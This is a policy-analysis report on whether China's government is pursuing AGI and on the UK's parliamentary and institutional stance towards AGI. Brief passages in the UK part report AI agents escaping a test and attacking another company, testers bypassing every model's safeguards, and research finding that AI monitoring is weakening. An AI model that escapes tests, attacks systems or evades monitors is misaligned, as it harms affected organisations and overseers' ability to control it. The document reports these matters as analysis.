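In Section 1535, Congress left open whether China is trying to build AGI. The Chinese government has never fully answered that question in public. It funds institutes that describe AGI as their goal, and since March 2026 its five-year plan has contained a phrase that may mean AGI. But it has published no date, test or budget for AGI, while it has published numerical targets for how widely people and businesses should use AI. Outsiders disagree about which of these facts matter more, partly over questions of translation.

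### A term with two meanings

Chinese researchers call AGI 通用人工智能 (*tongyong rengong zhineng*). *Rengong zhineng* means "artificial intelligence", and *tongyong* means "in common use" or "suitable for many purposes". The term doesn't imply a comparison with people, so it can equally describe a chatbot that writes both poems and computer code, as opposed to software that only reads X-rays.

Usage varies even among institutions close to the state. CCID (2025), a research institute under the industry ministry, opened a report on the *tongyong rengong zhineng* industry with figures on the market for large language models. Nobody was selling AGI at the time, so CCID must have meant general-purpose AI. The Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI) has the same term in its Chinese name, but its researchers want to build agents with the core cognitive abilities of people, which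 is much closer to AGI. Speakers can avoid the ambiguity by using the English abbreviation. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, did so when he called AGI a certainty in a September 2025 speech, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy*.

The most debated clause, 探索通用人工智能发展路径, is in the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026–2030). It literally means "explore *tongyong* artificial intelligence development paths". Xinhua, the state news agency, translated the draft in *China to advance smart economy, promote digital, intelligent development* (2026), and Euclera translated the final plan. Two specialists, Johanna Costigan and Paul Triolo, each translated the clause in DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), a collection of short commentaries.

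| Translator | What the plan wants China to explore |
|---|---|
| Xinhua | "development paths of artificial general intelligence" |
| Euclera | "pathways towards general AI" |
| Costigan | "development pathways toward general-purpose AI" |
| Triolo | "the development of artificial general intelligence" |

Xinhua's translation deserves some weight because the agency is state-owned. But its translators did not write the plan, and they may just have chosen the usual English equivalent.

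The surrounding text supports both meanings. In the next sentence, the planners call for *tongyong* large models to develop alongside models for particular industries, and the word clearly means "general-purpose". If it means the same in both sentences, the disputed clause is about versatile software. But Chinese companies were already selling general-purpose models in 2026, and a government has little reason to explore paths towards something its companies already sell. The planners probably meant AI that is more general than today's, without committing to the human level that American definitions usually require.

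### From the 2017 plan to "AI Plus"

In 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, published the country's first national AI strategy, the New Generation AI Development Plan (*新一代人工智能发展规划*). The council called AI a new focus of international competition and wanted China to gain a first-mover advantage. According to the OECD's *National New Generation AI Plan*, the goals were to match competitors by 2020, lead the world in some fields by 2025, and become the primary centre of AI innovation by 2030. By then the AI industry was to be worth 1 trillion yuan and related industries 10 trillion.

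The last item in the 2017 plan's list of research topics on big data is "data-driven" mathematical models and theory of general AI (*tongyong rengong zhineng*). Jamestown treats this phrase as the start of a policy on AGI. It is at least evidence that officials considered the subject worth funding, but they gave it no date or target of its own, as they did for the size of the industry.

On 28 April 2023 the Politburo, the Communist Party's 24 most senior leaders, asked officials to attach importance to developing general AI, create good conditions for innovation and guard against risks. OpenAI had released GPT-4 six weeks earlier. In the published summary of the Politburo's meeting on the economy, this request comes straight after a sentence on electric cars and charging stations, which suggests that the leaders were thinking of a new industry. The warning about risks could refer to false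 information or to machines beyond human control, so it doesn't show which meaning of general AI they intended.

Local governments went into more detail. In May 2023 Beijing's city government issued measures to promote general AI by pooling computing power, building open datasets and funding research on large models. It also wanted researchers to explore "new paths" to general AI through robots and systems modelled on the brain. The AGI meaning fits better here, because the city listed large models separately and seems to have wanted something beyond them. The wording also resembles the clause in the national plan three years later, although "explore" and "paths" are stock terms in Chinese policy documents.

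Other places used the term "general AI" for more ordinary purposes. Anhui province adopted a three-year plan for general AI and helped run a contest for general AI applications that drew more than 300 teams. Winners who moved their projects to the province could receive subsidies. Inner Mongolia, which has large data centres, held a similar contest for over 120 companies. In April 2025 Shanghai set up a programme that divided general AI into five fields, including AI for science and AI in physical machines.

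The central government's main AI policy, "AI Plus", came in August 2025 with the State Council's *国务院关于深入实施“人工智能+”行动的意见* (2025). It covers science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation. The State Council wants more than 70% adoption of smart devices, AI agents and similar products by 2027, and more than 90% by 2030. These targets measure how widely AI is used rather than how capable it is. China could meet them with products that existed when the State Council wrote them, and building AGI would not raise the adoption rate until people used it. Jamestown nonetheless argues that the policy made "applied AGI" a national benchmark.

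### Half a sentence in the 15th Five-Year Plan

China's five-year plans begin as Communist Party proposals. The Party's Central Committee adopted the proposal for the latest plan in October 2025, and the National People's Congress then had to turn it into a detailed outline, as CSET's *Proposal of the Central Committee of the Chinese Communist Party* explains. The Congress passed the plan on 12 March 2026.

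The clause on general AI makes up 12 of the 33 characters in its sentence, which is in a section on models and algorithms. The economist Martin Chorzempa, writing in DigiChina's collection, counts 52 mentions of AI in the plan, up from six in the previous one. Chapter 13, on digital technology across the economy and government, begins with AI Plus and also covers other subjects, including cloud computing and online public services. A box in the chapter lists uses of AI such as breeding crops, forecasting energy output, tutoring pupils and preventing disasters.

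Costigan considers the clause the closest the plan comes to AGI. But another box, on frontier science, lists building a "brain-inspired general intelligence system" as an aim under brain research, alongside work on brain diseases. The box's AI entry covers chips, software, model design, and research on how models reach decisions, but not general intelligence.

The planners also want feasibility studies of "ultra-large-scale" computing clusters, which would be useful for training very powerful models, but they do not order anyone to build one. They apply the plan's "extraordinary measures" to chips, machine tools, scientific instruments, basic software, advanced materials and biomanufacturing. This list is open-ended but does not include AI, although MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026) presents the measures as support for AI and quantum technology.

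Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) calls the plan the first consequential national policy document to mention AGI. The 2017 plan used the same Chinese characters, so the claim is true only if that use doesn't count. A reader raised a similar objection to an online post about the clause, titled *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*, saying the term had been in Chinese AI plans since 2017. A five-year plan is still a more prominent place for the term than a list of research topics, because it guides ministries and provinces in all areas of policy.

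The government's annual work report, which Premier Li Qiang presented in the same month, did not mention general AI. Costigan infers that leaders see it as a longer-term goal, not urgent enough for a one-year plan. Caixin's *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI* (2026) called the five-year plan's tone on AI "remarkably subdued" for a country with seven of the world's 28 best language models. Local officials have since written their own plans. The main numerical goals for 2030 in the Chongqing Municipal Government's *重庆市“十五五”人工智能发展规划（2026—2030年）* (2026) are a core AI industry worth more than 250 billion yuan and an adoption rate above 90%, the same rate as in AI Plus.

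### The case that AGI is a central aim

Jamestown's analyst wrote before the plan appeared, so the argument does not depend on the 2026 clause. The analyst argues that Chinese leaders pursue frontier research and wide use together, because use brings in money and public support for research, and research gives China control of the technology. If so, AI Plus's attention to factories and hospitals is not evidence against an interest in AGI.

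*Wuhan's AI Development* (Hannas, Chang and Chou, 2025) reports that some Chinese researchers doubt large language models will lead to AGI, because the models learn from fixed collections of text. These researchers want to place AI in a real or simulated environment, give it values to pursue, and let it learn from what happens. Under this approach, using AI in a city is itself a step towards AGI.

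Two groups are trying this in Wuhan. In 2021 the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, the technology company Huawei and a local development zone announced a platform for "autonomously controllable" general AI, intended first for the city's industry. In 2022 a second group, led by Peking University, opened an institute that is building a "social simulator" with millions of virtual people. Its developers want officials to use it to test the effects of decisions before making them. The AI would also learn from the simulated society. Hannas and colleagues add that the National Natural Science Foundation of China, a large public funder of research, supports such work in its guide for AGI projects.

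The second group's chief scientist is Song-Chun Zhu, a computer vision expert who used to teach at the University of California, Los Angeles. He returned to China in September 2020 to found BIGAI, with backing from the city of Beijing and the ministries of science and education. According to BIGAI's brochure *迈向通用人工智能* ("Towards General AI", 2026), Zhu started special classes in general AI at two leading universities in 2021. In 2023 BIGAI and Peking University set up a state key laboratory for general AI with Zhu as its director, and the education ministry supported a joint programme to train more researchers. In 2024 his team presented Tong Tong, a virtual little girl whom BIGAI calls the world's first general intelligent agent. Beijing's government mentioned her in its work report that year.

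The brochure is publicity, and Tong Tong's inclusion in a work report isn't evidence of what the system can do. But the laboratory and the training programme are good evidence that parts of the state pay for research on AGI in the strong sense of the term. Hannas and colleagues go further, calling AGI a national goal, which is harder to establish from projects in one city.

The computing power in Wuhan also suggests a modest effort, at least by American standards. The centre that hosts the first group's main model had a capacity of 400 petaflops in September 2024, or 4 × 10¹⁷ operations per second. If its operators measure capacity as Nvidia does, that equals about 400 H100 chips. Running at 40% of capacity, the centre would need about 20 years to perform 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in Biden's Order 14110. The whole city was expecting 75 times as much capacity in 2025, which could in theory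 reach the threshold in a little over three months, but it is spread over several centres with many users. Zhu would reply that his method needs far less data than large language models do, in which case the comparison shows only that the Wuhan researchers are not copying American companies.

Jamestown's argument has a different weakness. The analyst counts both frontier research and the spread of ordinary AI products as evidence of an AGI strategy, so almost any active AI policy would confirm it. The analyst also reads AGI into speeches that never mention it, on the grounds that Chinese officials have included general intelligence in "new generation AI" since 2017.

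### The case that policy aims at application

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at the University of Cambridge, and the independent researcher Kristy Loke take the opposite view in The Wire China's *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are*. They write that most of China's influential policy advisers do not think AGI is imminent, and consider current methods a promising step towards it but probably not enough. Top leaders had not made AGI a national priority, and it was unclear whether they wanted it. The leaders wanted AI to bring growth that no longer depends on cheap exports. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke saw no sign of a large state project to build AGI.

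They wrote in 2025, so the new plan tested their view as well as Jamestown's. The clause on general AI weakens the claim that leaders were indifferent to the subject but supports the claim that they had not made it a priority. Jamestown had predicted more prescriptive targets for computing, model ability and the use of agents. The plan's chapters on AI promise a system for evaluating models but set no level of ability for them to reach.

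Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, was more categorical in testimony to a House committee a month after the plan came out. He said that Chinese policymakers' goal "is not to achieve AGI" but to use AI as a general-purpose technology across the economy (Chan, 2026). In Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, he names efficiency, adoption and the use of AI in physical products as the areas where Chinese companies compete hardest. The German Marshall Fund's *China's Next Technology Push* gives much the same reading of the five-year plan.

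Economists use "general-purpose technology" to describe inventions such as electricity, which change many industries at once. A government that sees AI this way cares less about who builds the strongest model than about who uses AI well. But leaders may expect more from AI than from electricity without expecting AGI. In *China's next five-year bet on AI*, Arcesati writes that Beijing regards AI as unlike any other general-purpose technology. Arcesati expected planners to bet heavily on robots and similar systems.

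American Affairs' *National Orchestration and Provincial Competition* argues for a third view, that the central government supports several approaches and has not yet chosen one. This view best explains the mixed evidence. The government gave AGI only half a sentence, which it probably would not have done if it were sure AGI was near. But it also gave Zhu a state key laboratory, which it would not have done if it were sure AGI was a fantasy.

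### Spending, institutions and speeches

China spends much less than the United States on the computing power that American companies consider necessary for AGI. Alibaba, one of the country's largest AI companies, plans to invest over $53 billion over three years, or about $18 billion a year. Chan compares this with the roughly $80 billion that Microsoft spent in 2025, and puts the combined 2026 plans of Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft at $650 billion. China's national fund for AI companies started with 60 billion yuan ($8.2 billion), about an eightieth of that $650 billion. The Bank of China has announced another 1 trillion yuan in financing, but this covers the whole industry, from chips to applications.

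These figures don't settle the dispute. Nearly all of the American money is private, so by the same test the US government is not racing to AGI either. Chinese companies might also spend more if they could, but they have less capital and American chip controls limit what they can buy.

The subsidies officials choose to offer are a more useful guide to their priorities. According to American Affairs, the city of Hangzhou pays 1 million yuan to a company that makes its model open source, and 5 million yuan for products with uses in manufacturing and heavy industry. Beijing refunds 40% of the cost of computing on Chinese chips and 30% on foreign ones. Both cities reward application or self-reliance, and neither bases these payments on how close a model comes to human ability.

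China has announced nothing for AGI comparable to its drive to make its own chips, which Chan describes as "Manhattan Project-like". The government has named the chip industry in its plans, promised extraordinary measures and supported equipment makers, while Huawei coordinates a network of factories and suppliers. Chinese leaders therefore know how to organise such an effort and don't hide its existence. But the chip programme is also what one would expect early in a long pursuit of AGI, since a government that lacked advanced chips would sensibly start with them.

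In March 2023, as a member of a national body that advises the government, Zhu called for AGI to have the status of "two bombs, one satellite", the programme that gave China nuclear weapons and its first satellite. A US commission proposed a "Manhattan Project" for AGI twenty months later. The Politburo used the term general AI in April 2023, which may reflect Zhu's influence, though the success of ChatGPT would explain it equally well. China's leaders did not announce a programme of the kind Zhu had proposed.

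Xi Jinping spoke about AI at two Politburo study sessions, in October 2018 and April 2025. At the first he urged scientists to enter the "uncharted zones" of AI and called the technology a strategic lever in global competition. At the second he wanted China to "seize the decisive opportunity". Jamestown, which relies heavily on these speeches, concedes that he did not use the term AGI in 2018 and does not quote him using it in 2025. The official headline on the second session focused on self-reliance and an "orientation towards application" (应用导向).

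In July 2025 Xi asked whether every province really had to develop AI, computing power and electric cars. A leader who believed that the first country to reach AGI would win a lasting advantage might have tolerated some waste. Such a leader might also have wanted to stop the waste to concentrate resources on the best laboratories, but Xi's published remarks were about poor investment. When Xi visited Washington in September 2026, he agreed to a channel for AI incidents and said that AI must stay under human control. He could have done both whether or not he believed that AGI would bring a lasting advantage.

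### Companies that want AGI

The heads of several Chinese companies have stated much more ambitious goals than their government has. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, has said that he wants to create AGI. The chief executives of Moonshot and Zhipu, two other leading developers, intend to reach it by scaling up language models. Wu said in his 2025 speech that the ultimate goal was artificial superintelligence. Jamestown cites Wu's statement and DeepSeek's success as signs that the "Party-state" now considers general intelligence attainable, but neither is evidence of what officials think. Wu also has a commercial reason to make such a statement, because Alibaba sells the cloud computing that such systems would need.

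Companies have influenced the state before. Triolo and Goodrich (2018) point out in *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead* that China's technology giants had invested heavily in AI well before the government set targets in 2017, so officials were supporting an existing industry. Later policies also followed advances by companies. The Politburo's sentence came after ChatGPT, and AI Plus came after DeepSeek's breakthrough of January 2025.

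The companies have had access to the government, but it has not adopted their goal of building AGI. Liang took part in a meeting on 20 January 2025 at which Premier Li heard comments on the draft of that year's work report. In the final report, Li supported the wide application of large models but did not make AGI a target. By the tests of influence described earlier, Liang's company had an opportunity to shape policy, but its most distinctive aim does not appear in the report. We don't know what Liang asked for.

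The state also influences the companies. Charles Sun, another contributor to DigiChina's collection, describes how subsidies and purchasing rules make it profitable for them to follow official priorities. The finance ministry has proposed a 20% price advantage for domestic products in government purchasing. Zhipu adapted its models to Chinese chips before the five-year plan was final, because public contracts increasingly depended on doing so. Costigan thinks companies may talk about AGI but know the government does not want it to become the sole aim of Chinese AI.

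The new plan proposes giving businesses a larger part in major national decisions on technology, and letting companies that lead state research projects choose the technical approach and distribute the funds. If DeepSeek or Alibaba led such a project, it could pursue AGI with public money even though no minister had made AGI a national goal.

### How each reading serves American arguments

If China is racing to AGI, any delay in the United States looks dangerous. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke describe how American companies have used the claim that China is racing to ask for more power stations, access to copyrighted data and an end to state regulation. OpenAI warned officials that otherwise "America loses, as does the success of democratic AI". The same claim supported the proposal for a government-funded "Manhattan Project", so people who agree about China can still disagree about whether the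 state or the market should develop AGI. Hannas and colleagues, drawing on their research in Wuhan, argue more modestly that the United States and its allies lack a reliable system for tracking Chinese AI and may miss progress that doesn't look like their own.

Writers also draw policy conclusions from the view that China is not racing to build AGI. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke see a China that is not racing as a possible partner on safety, and think the United States should take the opportunity. Chan wants Washington to support open-source models and technical standards, and worries that the United States is making a "giant, risky bet on AGI". American Affairs also emphasises China's interest in applying AI, but finds it alarming, because a country that puts AI into every factory might overtake one that merely has the best model. It calls for competing with China rather than cooperating.

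So a person's view of Beijing's intentions does not determine which policy they should prefer. Chinese companies might also come close to AGI without a state programme, as American ones have tried to do. An American official worried about that needs to know what DeepSeek and its competitors can build, and a phrase in a five-year plan is little help.

### Evidence that would settle the dispute

An official definition would be the best way to settle the argument over how to translate *tongyong rengong zhineng*. A ministry could write, for example, that the term means systems that match people at most cognitive tasks. The promised system for evaluating models could also settle the argument. Tests of whether a model can learn unfamiliar tasks or carry out research by itself would suggest that officials are measuring progress towards AGI, while tests of reliability in factories and clinics would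 suggest that they are not.

The planners also intend to launch major science projects with a horizon of 2035. If one of them had AGI as its stated aim, with a budget and a responsible ministry, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke's main argument would no longer hold. The feasibility studies for very large computing clusters matter for the same reason. If the state reserved a cluster for one or two laboratories to train a single enormous model, that would be strong evidence of a race, while renting out its computing power to thousands of businesses would be evidence for Chan's view.

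A secret programme is harder to rule out, but it would need large amounts of electricity and chips that China is short of. If advanced chips disappeared from the market while known companies could not get them, analysts would have a reason to look for a secret programme. The public part of the Pentagon committee's report, due in January 2027, could show whether American intelligence agencies have seen anything that is not in China's published plans.

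## The United Kingdom: a position given in parliamentary answers and company agreements

The British government has not published a policy on AGI either, but its ministers find the subject harder to avoid than Chinese leaders do because members of both Houses of Parliament can question them. From November 2025, Labour ministers repeatedly gave much the same answer, that experts disagree about AGI and the possibility must be taken seriously. They had promised a law on the most powerful models but did not introduce it, and they signed voluntary agreements with three companies working towards AGI. A year later the prime minister, Andy Burnham, went well beyond the usual answer and warned of a "dangerous tipping point".

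### Conservative ministers and the Bletchley summit

In May 2023 a peer asked what the government thought of warnings from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who had just left Google. Viscount Camrose, the minister for AI, replied by describing a recent white paper that left regulation to existing regulators and proposed a register of AI risks. His reply, republished in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), does not mention AGI, although he and the Secretary of State had met Hinton that month. The term was known in Westminster, since the House of Lords Library (2023) defined it for peers in July.

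Rishi Sunak's government was more worried about AGI than that answer suggests. It gave £100 million to what became the Frontier AI Taskforce and chose Ian Hogarth to chair it. Hogarth, a technology investor, had recently published an essay urging a slower race to "God-like AI", and ministers probably would not have chosen him if they had considered AGI a fantasy. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute in November 2023.

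*Future risks of frontier AI*, which the Government Office for Science published in October 2023, argues against building policy around AGI because a model's risks come from what it can do and how people use it, not from the breadth of its abilities. By this reasoning, a model that can help someone make a nerve agent is dangerous even if it is useless at everything else, and the state should test for that ability whether or not anyone calls the model AGI. The argument is weaker for loss of control, because an agent that can hack, earn money and do research might escape supervision in ways that none of these abilities would allow alone. The paper does consider AGI in one of its scenarios for 2030, in which a large laboratory launches a service it calls AGI and the evidence seems to support the claim. The dispute over GPT-6 Astra arose four years before the date of that scenario.

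Sunak discussed superintelligence in a speech that month. He said that people could lose control of AI completely in the most unlikely but extreme cases, but that nobody needed to lose sleep over this yet. He also said Britain would not rush to regulate. A week later he hosted the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Ministers had announced it in UK Parliament's *UK Artificial Intelligence Policy Update* (2023) as the first major international summit on the safe use of AI. A minister recalled in the House of Commons' *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) that 28 countries and the European Union signed the Bletchley declaration. The signatories warned of "serious, even catastrophic" harm from advanced AI but did not use the term AGI.

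Leading companies also agreed at Bletchley to let governments test their models before release. In Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks. Neither promise was legally enforceable. The government's legislative programme, announced days after Bletchley, contained no AI bill. When the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee asked about this, Secretary of State Michelle Donelan gave it no reason to expect one that session.

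### The standard answer on AGI

Labour won the July 2024 election. The table shows how its ministers answered questions about AGI and superintelligence over the next two years. The records come from the websites Parallel Parliament and Westminster Brief.

| Date | Minister | Subject of the question | Key wording | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | A minister in the Lords | The government's AI action plan | "We remain committed to bringing forward AI legislation" | Westminster Brief |
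| 7 November 2025 | Baroness Lloyd | Superintelligence and national security | "considerable debate and uncertainty" | Parallel Parliament |
| 3 December 2025 | Kanishka Narayan | Monitoring and regulating superintelligence | "taking further steps, where required" | Parallel Parliament |
| 21 January 2026 | Kanishka Narayan | Safety mechanisms for AGI | "preparing for the possibility of very rapid AI progress" | Parallel Parliament |
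| 3 February 2026 | Lord Leong | When superintelligence will arrive | "Some experts believe that AI could exceed human capabilities by 2030" | Parallel Parliament |
| 5 March 2026 | Kanishka Narayan | Preparing for loss of control | "taken seriously by many experts" | Parallel Parliament |

The answers from November to January share whole sentences. Ministers acknowledged "considerable debate and uncertainty" about AGI, said the possibility of its development "must be taken seriously", and described the institute's research. Lloyd used the same text again on 17 December, according to Parallel Parliament. Civil servants draft written answers and reuse approved wording, so the repetition is good evidence that there was an agreed line, but not that Lloyd and Narayan had separately reached the same view.

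With this line, the government concedes that AGI is possible. It gives no date and does not say whether Britain wants AGI, who should build it or what limits should apply. Small edits changed the emphasis. In December, Narayan said the institute's evidence would equip the government to "understand" the risks, and in January he said it would equip the government to "prepare for" them. He also replaced a vague promise of further steps with a reference to rapid progress that could transform society and national security. These changes may reflect more concern, or he may have just been answering a different question.

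Leong was the first of these ministers to mention a date, but he attributed it to "some experts". In March, Narayan likewise said that many experts take loss of control seriously. By reporting other people's beliefs, the ministers avoid having to defend a forecast. In Westminster Brief's *Superintelligent AI*, a peer quoted a more direct warning from the head of MI5, the domestic intelligence service, about autonomous systems that "may evade human oversight and control".

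Ministers were clearer about what they would not do. *UK govt counters AI superintelligence moratorium call with strategic safety push* (Hersey, 2026) reported that one minister rejected a call in the Lords for an international moratorium on superintelligence, arguing that Britain would best protect itself by becoming a global leader in developing and deploying AI. Jay Clayton later made a similar case for American leadership, but it is harder to make for Britain because none of the leading developers is British-owned.

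### From a promised law to a growth plan

Labour's 2024 manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models", as quoted in LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025). In October 2024 Feryal Clark, a technology minister, said in a parliamentary answer that the government would also give the institute a statutory basis, and three days later she promised a consultation "shortly" (both answers are on Parallel Parliament). The plan to legislate was the largest difference from Conservative policy.

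In January 2025 the government published the AI Opportunities Action Plan, written by the technology investor Matt Clifford, and accepted all 50 of its recommendations. Clifford had earlier helped prepare the Bletchley summit for Sunak. His plan concentrated on computing power, wider use of AI and support for British companies, so ministers had a different measure of success from the one in the manifesto. When an MP asked about progress that July, Clark listed an agreement with Anthropic, meetings on energy and applications for special data centre zones, according to Parallel Parliament.

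On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. His department's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* says the institute would study serious dangers such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and not work on bias or freedom of speech. Kyle said the institute's work "won't change". The institute later described a "clearer, more focused remit".

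Kyle announced the new name three days after JD Vance dismissed "hand-wringing about safety" in Paris, and four months before Washington dropped "safety" from its own institute's name. The timing suggests that Kyle wanted to avoid a quarrel with the new US administration, but he may also have wanted a name that the British public would understand. In his *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, he rejected "the doomsayers and the pessimists" but kept research on how AI could undermine human control. He called losing control of advanced systems potentially "catastrophic", according to City AM's *Kendall faces tough test to rescue UK's broken AI policy*.

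In June 2025 ministers still hoped to consult on the bill by the end of the year. *Marea Britanie amână reglementarea inteligenței artificiale și plănuiește o lege mai cuprinzătoare*, from the Romanian news agency Mediafax, reported that month that the government had postponed a narrow bill requiring companies to submit their models to the institute for testing. The government reportedly did so to stay in line with the Trump administration and avoid discouraging investment. Kyle planned a broader bill that would also cover copyright, a much more contentious subject.

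By September, Clark was writing that regulators should deal with most AI systems "at the point of use", according to Parallel Parliament. Under that approach, the medicines regulator examines an AI system used in a hospital and the financial regulator examines one used in a bank. The manifesto's proposal would have covered the developer, whereas neither of these regulators has a reason to examine a model that is still in the laboratory. OpenAI's agents were still in the laboratory in July 2026, when they escaped a test and attacked another company.

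When a peer asked in 2026 for a timetable for AGI legislation, the minister again pointed to existing regulators, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*. Burnham replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister in July, but Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* reported in September that there was still no government bill. Ministers had also rejected a "kill switch" for shutting down models in an emergency.

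The Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced his own bill that month to ban superintelligence. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) notes that the campaign group ControlAI drafted it. The bill defines superintelligence as AI that can seriously damage British security by subverting or displacing the authorities. It therefore tests for power over the state, whereas the American bills compare AI with human abilities. A specialised hacking system that could disable the police and the army might qualify, even if it could do nothing else. Without government support, the bill had little chance of becoming law.

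Labour therefore kept much of the Conservative approach, including voluntary testing, reliance on existing regulators and the same institute under a new name. Kyle's claim that "security and innovation go hand in hand" also resembles Camrose's remark to a parliamentary committee in 2023 that the choice between them might be "a false dichotomy". But after leaving office, Camrose, using his own name, Jonathan Berry, called for binding global rules with "tripwires" for very powerful models, according to City AM's *MPs push for stricter AI rules as UK lags*.

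### Agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind

The government announced its agreement with Anthropic on the day Kyle renamed the institute. Both sides agreed to share ideas on using AI in public services and science, and Anthropic would explore how its Claude models could help government agencies. In July 2025 OpenAI agreed to explore investing in British data centres and to share technical information with the institute, while the government would look for uses of OpenAI's models in areas such as justice and education. In December Google DeepMind offered to give British scientists access to advanced models and to help make government "more streamlined", as Computer Weekly put it. DeepMind also planned an automated laboratory for materials research.

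All three agreements are memorandums of understanding, which British departments use to record intentions without creating legally enforceable duties. Neither side can sue if OpenAI builds no data centre or the government buys nothing from it. In the announcements, none of the companies promises to warn ministers before building AGI.

Ministers had a practical case for working this way. Officials cannot test a model before release unless its developer provides it, and Kyle said that the institute's research was "rooted in the strength of our partnerships" with leading companies. The institute had tested more than 30 advanced systems by the time it published its *Frontier AI Trends Report* in December 2025. Companies might be less open with officials who could use what they learned to fine them. They might also release new models later in Britain, or not at all, if the law there were stricter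 than elsewhere. Supporters of the agreements could also argue that they bring the country investment and better public services.

Critics think the government gave away too much for promises that a company can withdraw. The campaign group Foxglove called the OpenAI agreement "hopelessly vague" and pointed to the commercial value of the data that British public bodies hold. The case for binding rules became stronger in September 2026, when the *Financial Times* reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute. LBC's *PM acknowledges AI 'risks'* reports that the Liberal Democrat leader, Ed Davey, asked Burnham about this. The prime minister replied that AI posed risks to national security but could help keep the country safe. His officials said the institute was still working closely with Anthropic and had tested GPT-6 Astra before release.

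A government that wanted Anthropic's next model would have good reason not to criticise the company in public. That could explain Burnham's mild reply, though prime ministers often avoid discussing individual companies for other reasons.

Access also depends on the American government. LBC's *AI breach of UK cyber defences 'likely, if not inevitable', minister warns* reports that the White House banned British access to the latest models from American companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, and reversed the ban after Narayan lobbied against it. If the ban explains Anthropic's decision, the company could not have shared its model. A British testing law would not have removed this difficulty, because a company subject to both would have had to break either the ban or the law, or leave the British market. The same problem applies to Google DeepMind, which is based in London but owned by the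 American company Alphabet.

The government has responded to this dependence with the Sovereign AI Unit, which has £500 million to turn British start-ups into "national AI champions" and secure access to critical AI. That is less than 1% of the roughly $80 billion Microsoft spent in 2025. The money could help British companies lead in particular fields, but it could not pay for a rival to OpenAI.

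### What the institute found and what ministers said

In December 2025, while ministers were telling Parliament about debate and uncertainty, the institute published measurements of AI models' abilities and safeguards. The department summarised them in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. Models completed around 50% of apprentice-level cyber tasks, up from under 9% in 2023, and the length of some cyber tasks they could do alone was doubling about every eight months. Safeguards had also improved. Testers needed several hours, up from minutes, to find a general way around a model's safety rules, but they could still get past the protections of every system.

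Narayan welcomed "evidence, not speculation". The evidence did not settle whether AGI was coming, since success at hacking or software tasks does not show that a model can do most cognitive work. But the institute had measured rapid progress in several of the abilities that worried officials, so "considerable debate" was a poor description of what they knew. Ministers were more direct about a specific danger. In April 2026, Kendall and Jarvis (2026) told business leaders in *AI cyber threats* that new models could do hacking work that had once required rare expertise.

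By February 2026 the institute estimated that the doubling time for cyber tasks had fallen below five months, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. At five months, the length of task a model can complete grows more than fivefold in a year, compared with about 2.8-fold at eight months. On 1 December the institute reported that GPT-6.2 Astra had solved its hardest simulated attack in just over five hours. The test had taken five months to build, and a model solved it the first time the institute used it, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test*. The simulated network had no human defenders, so the result does not show that the model could break into a well-protected company.

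Its report of 2 December deals with monitoring. Developers commonly have one AI model review another's actions, and sometimes its written reasoning, so that they can block harmful actions in time. This works only if the monitored model's behaviour or reasoning reveals the harmful action. In May, *Loss of Oversight*, by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, used 25 expert interviews to assess how such oversight might weaken. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), then tracked the properties that monitoring depends on in tests of unreleased models. Many were weakening, some faster than the team had expected.

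In a summary of the report *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the institute mentions recent incidents in which AI agents did not behave as intended, one of them during the institute's own testing. It also says that "alignment is not solved", which is more definite than anything in the ministers' standard answer.

### Burnham's warning

Ministers' language had started to change before the monitoring report. In October 2026 Narayan, whom Burnham had promoted to attend Cabinet, said that the world was entering "the age of superintelligence". The phrase is limited evidence of a change, because Trump had just made "Super Intelligence" the official American name for all AI. But Narayan also said that a breach of Britain's cyber defences was "likely, if not inevitable", and he no longer attributed the warning to unnamed experts. He had also given the earlier, cautious answers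 under Starmer, so a change of minister does not explain the difference. The summer's incidents with escaped agents are a more likely cause.

On 30 November Burnham told senior MPs that AI might soon improve itself with little or no human involvement. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), he called for a principle that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". The announcement is the strongest British statement on the subject so far, but it contains neither "AGI" nor "superintelligence", so a search for either term would miss it.

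Burnham relied on a four-page letter from the AI Security Institute (2026), dated the previous day. The institute believed that AI's abilities could outpace people's ability to control them, but it remained "highly uncertain", according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. Burnham read that qualification to the MPs, but his quoted statement in the announcement omits it. The prime minister now sounded slightly more certain of the danger than the institute, whereas ministers in 2025 had sounded less certain.

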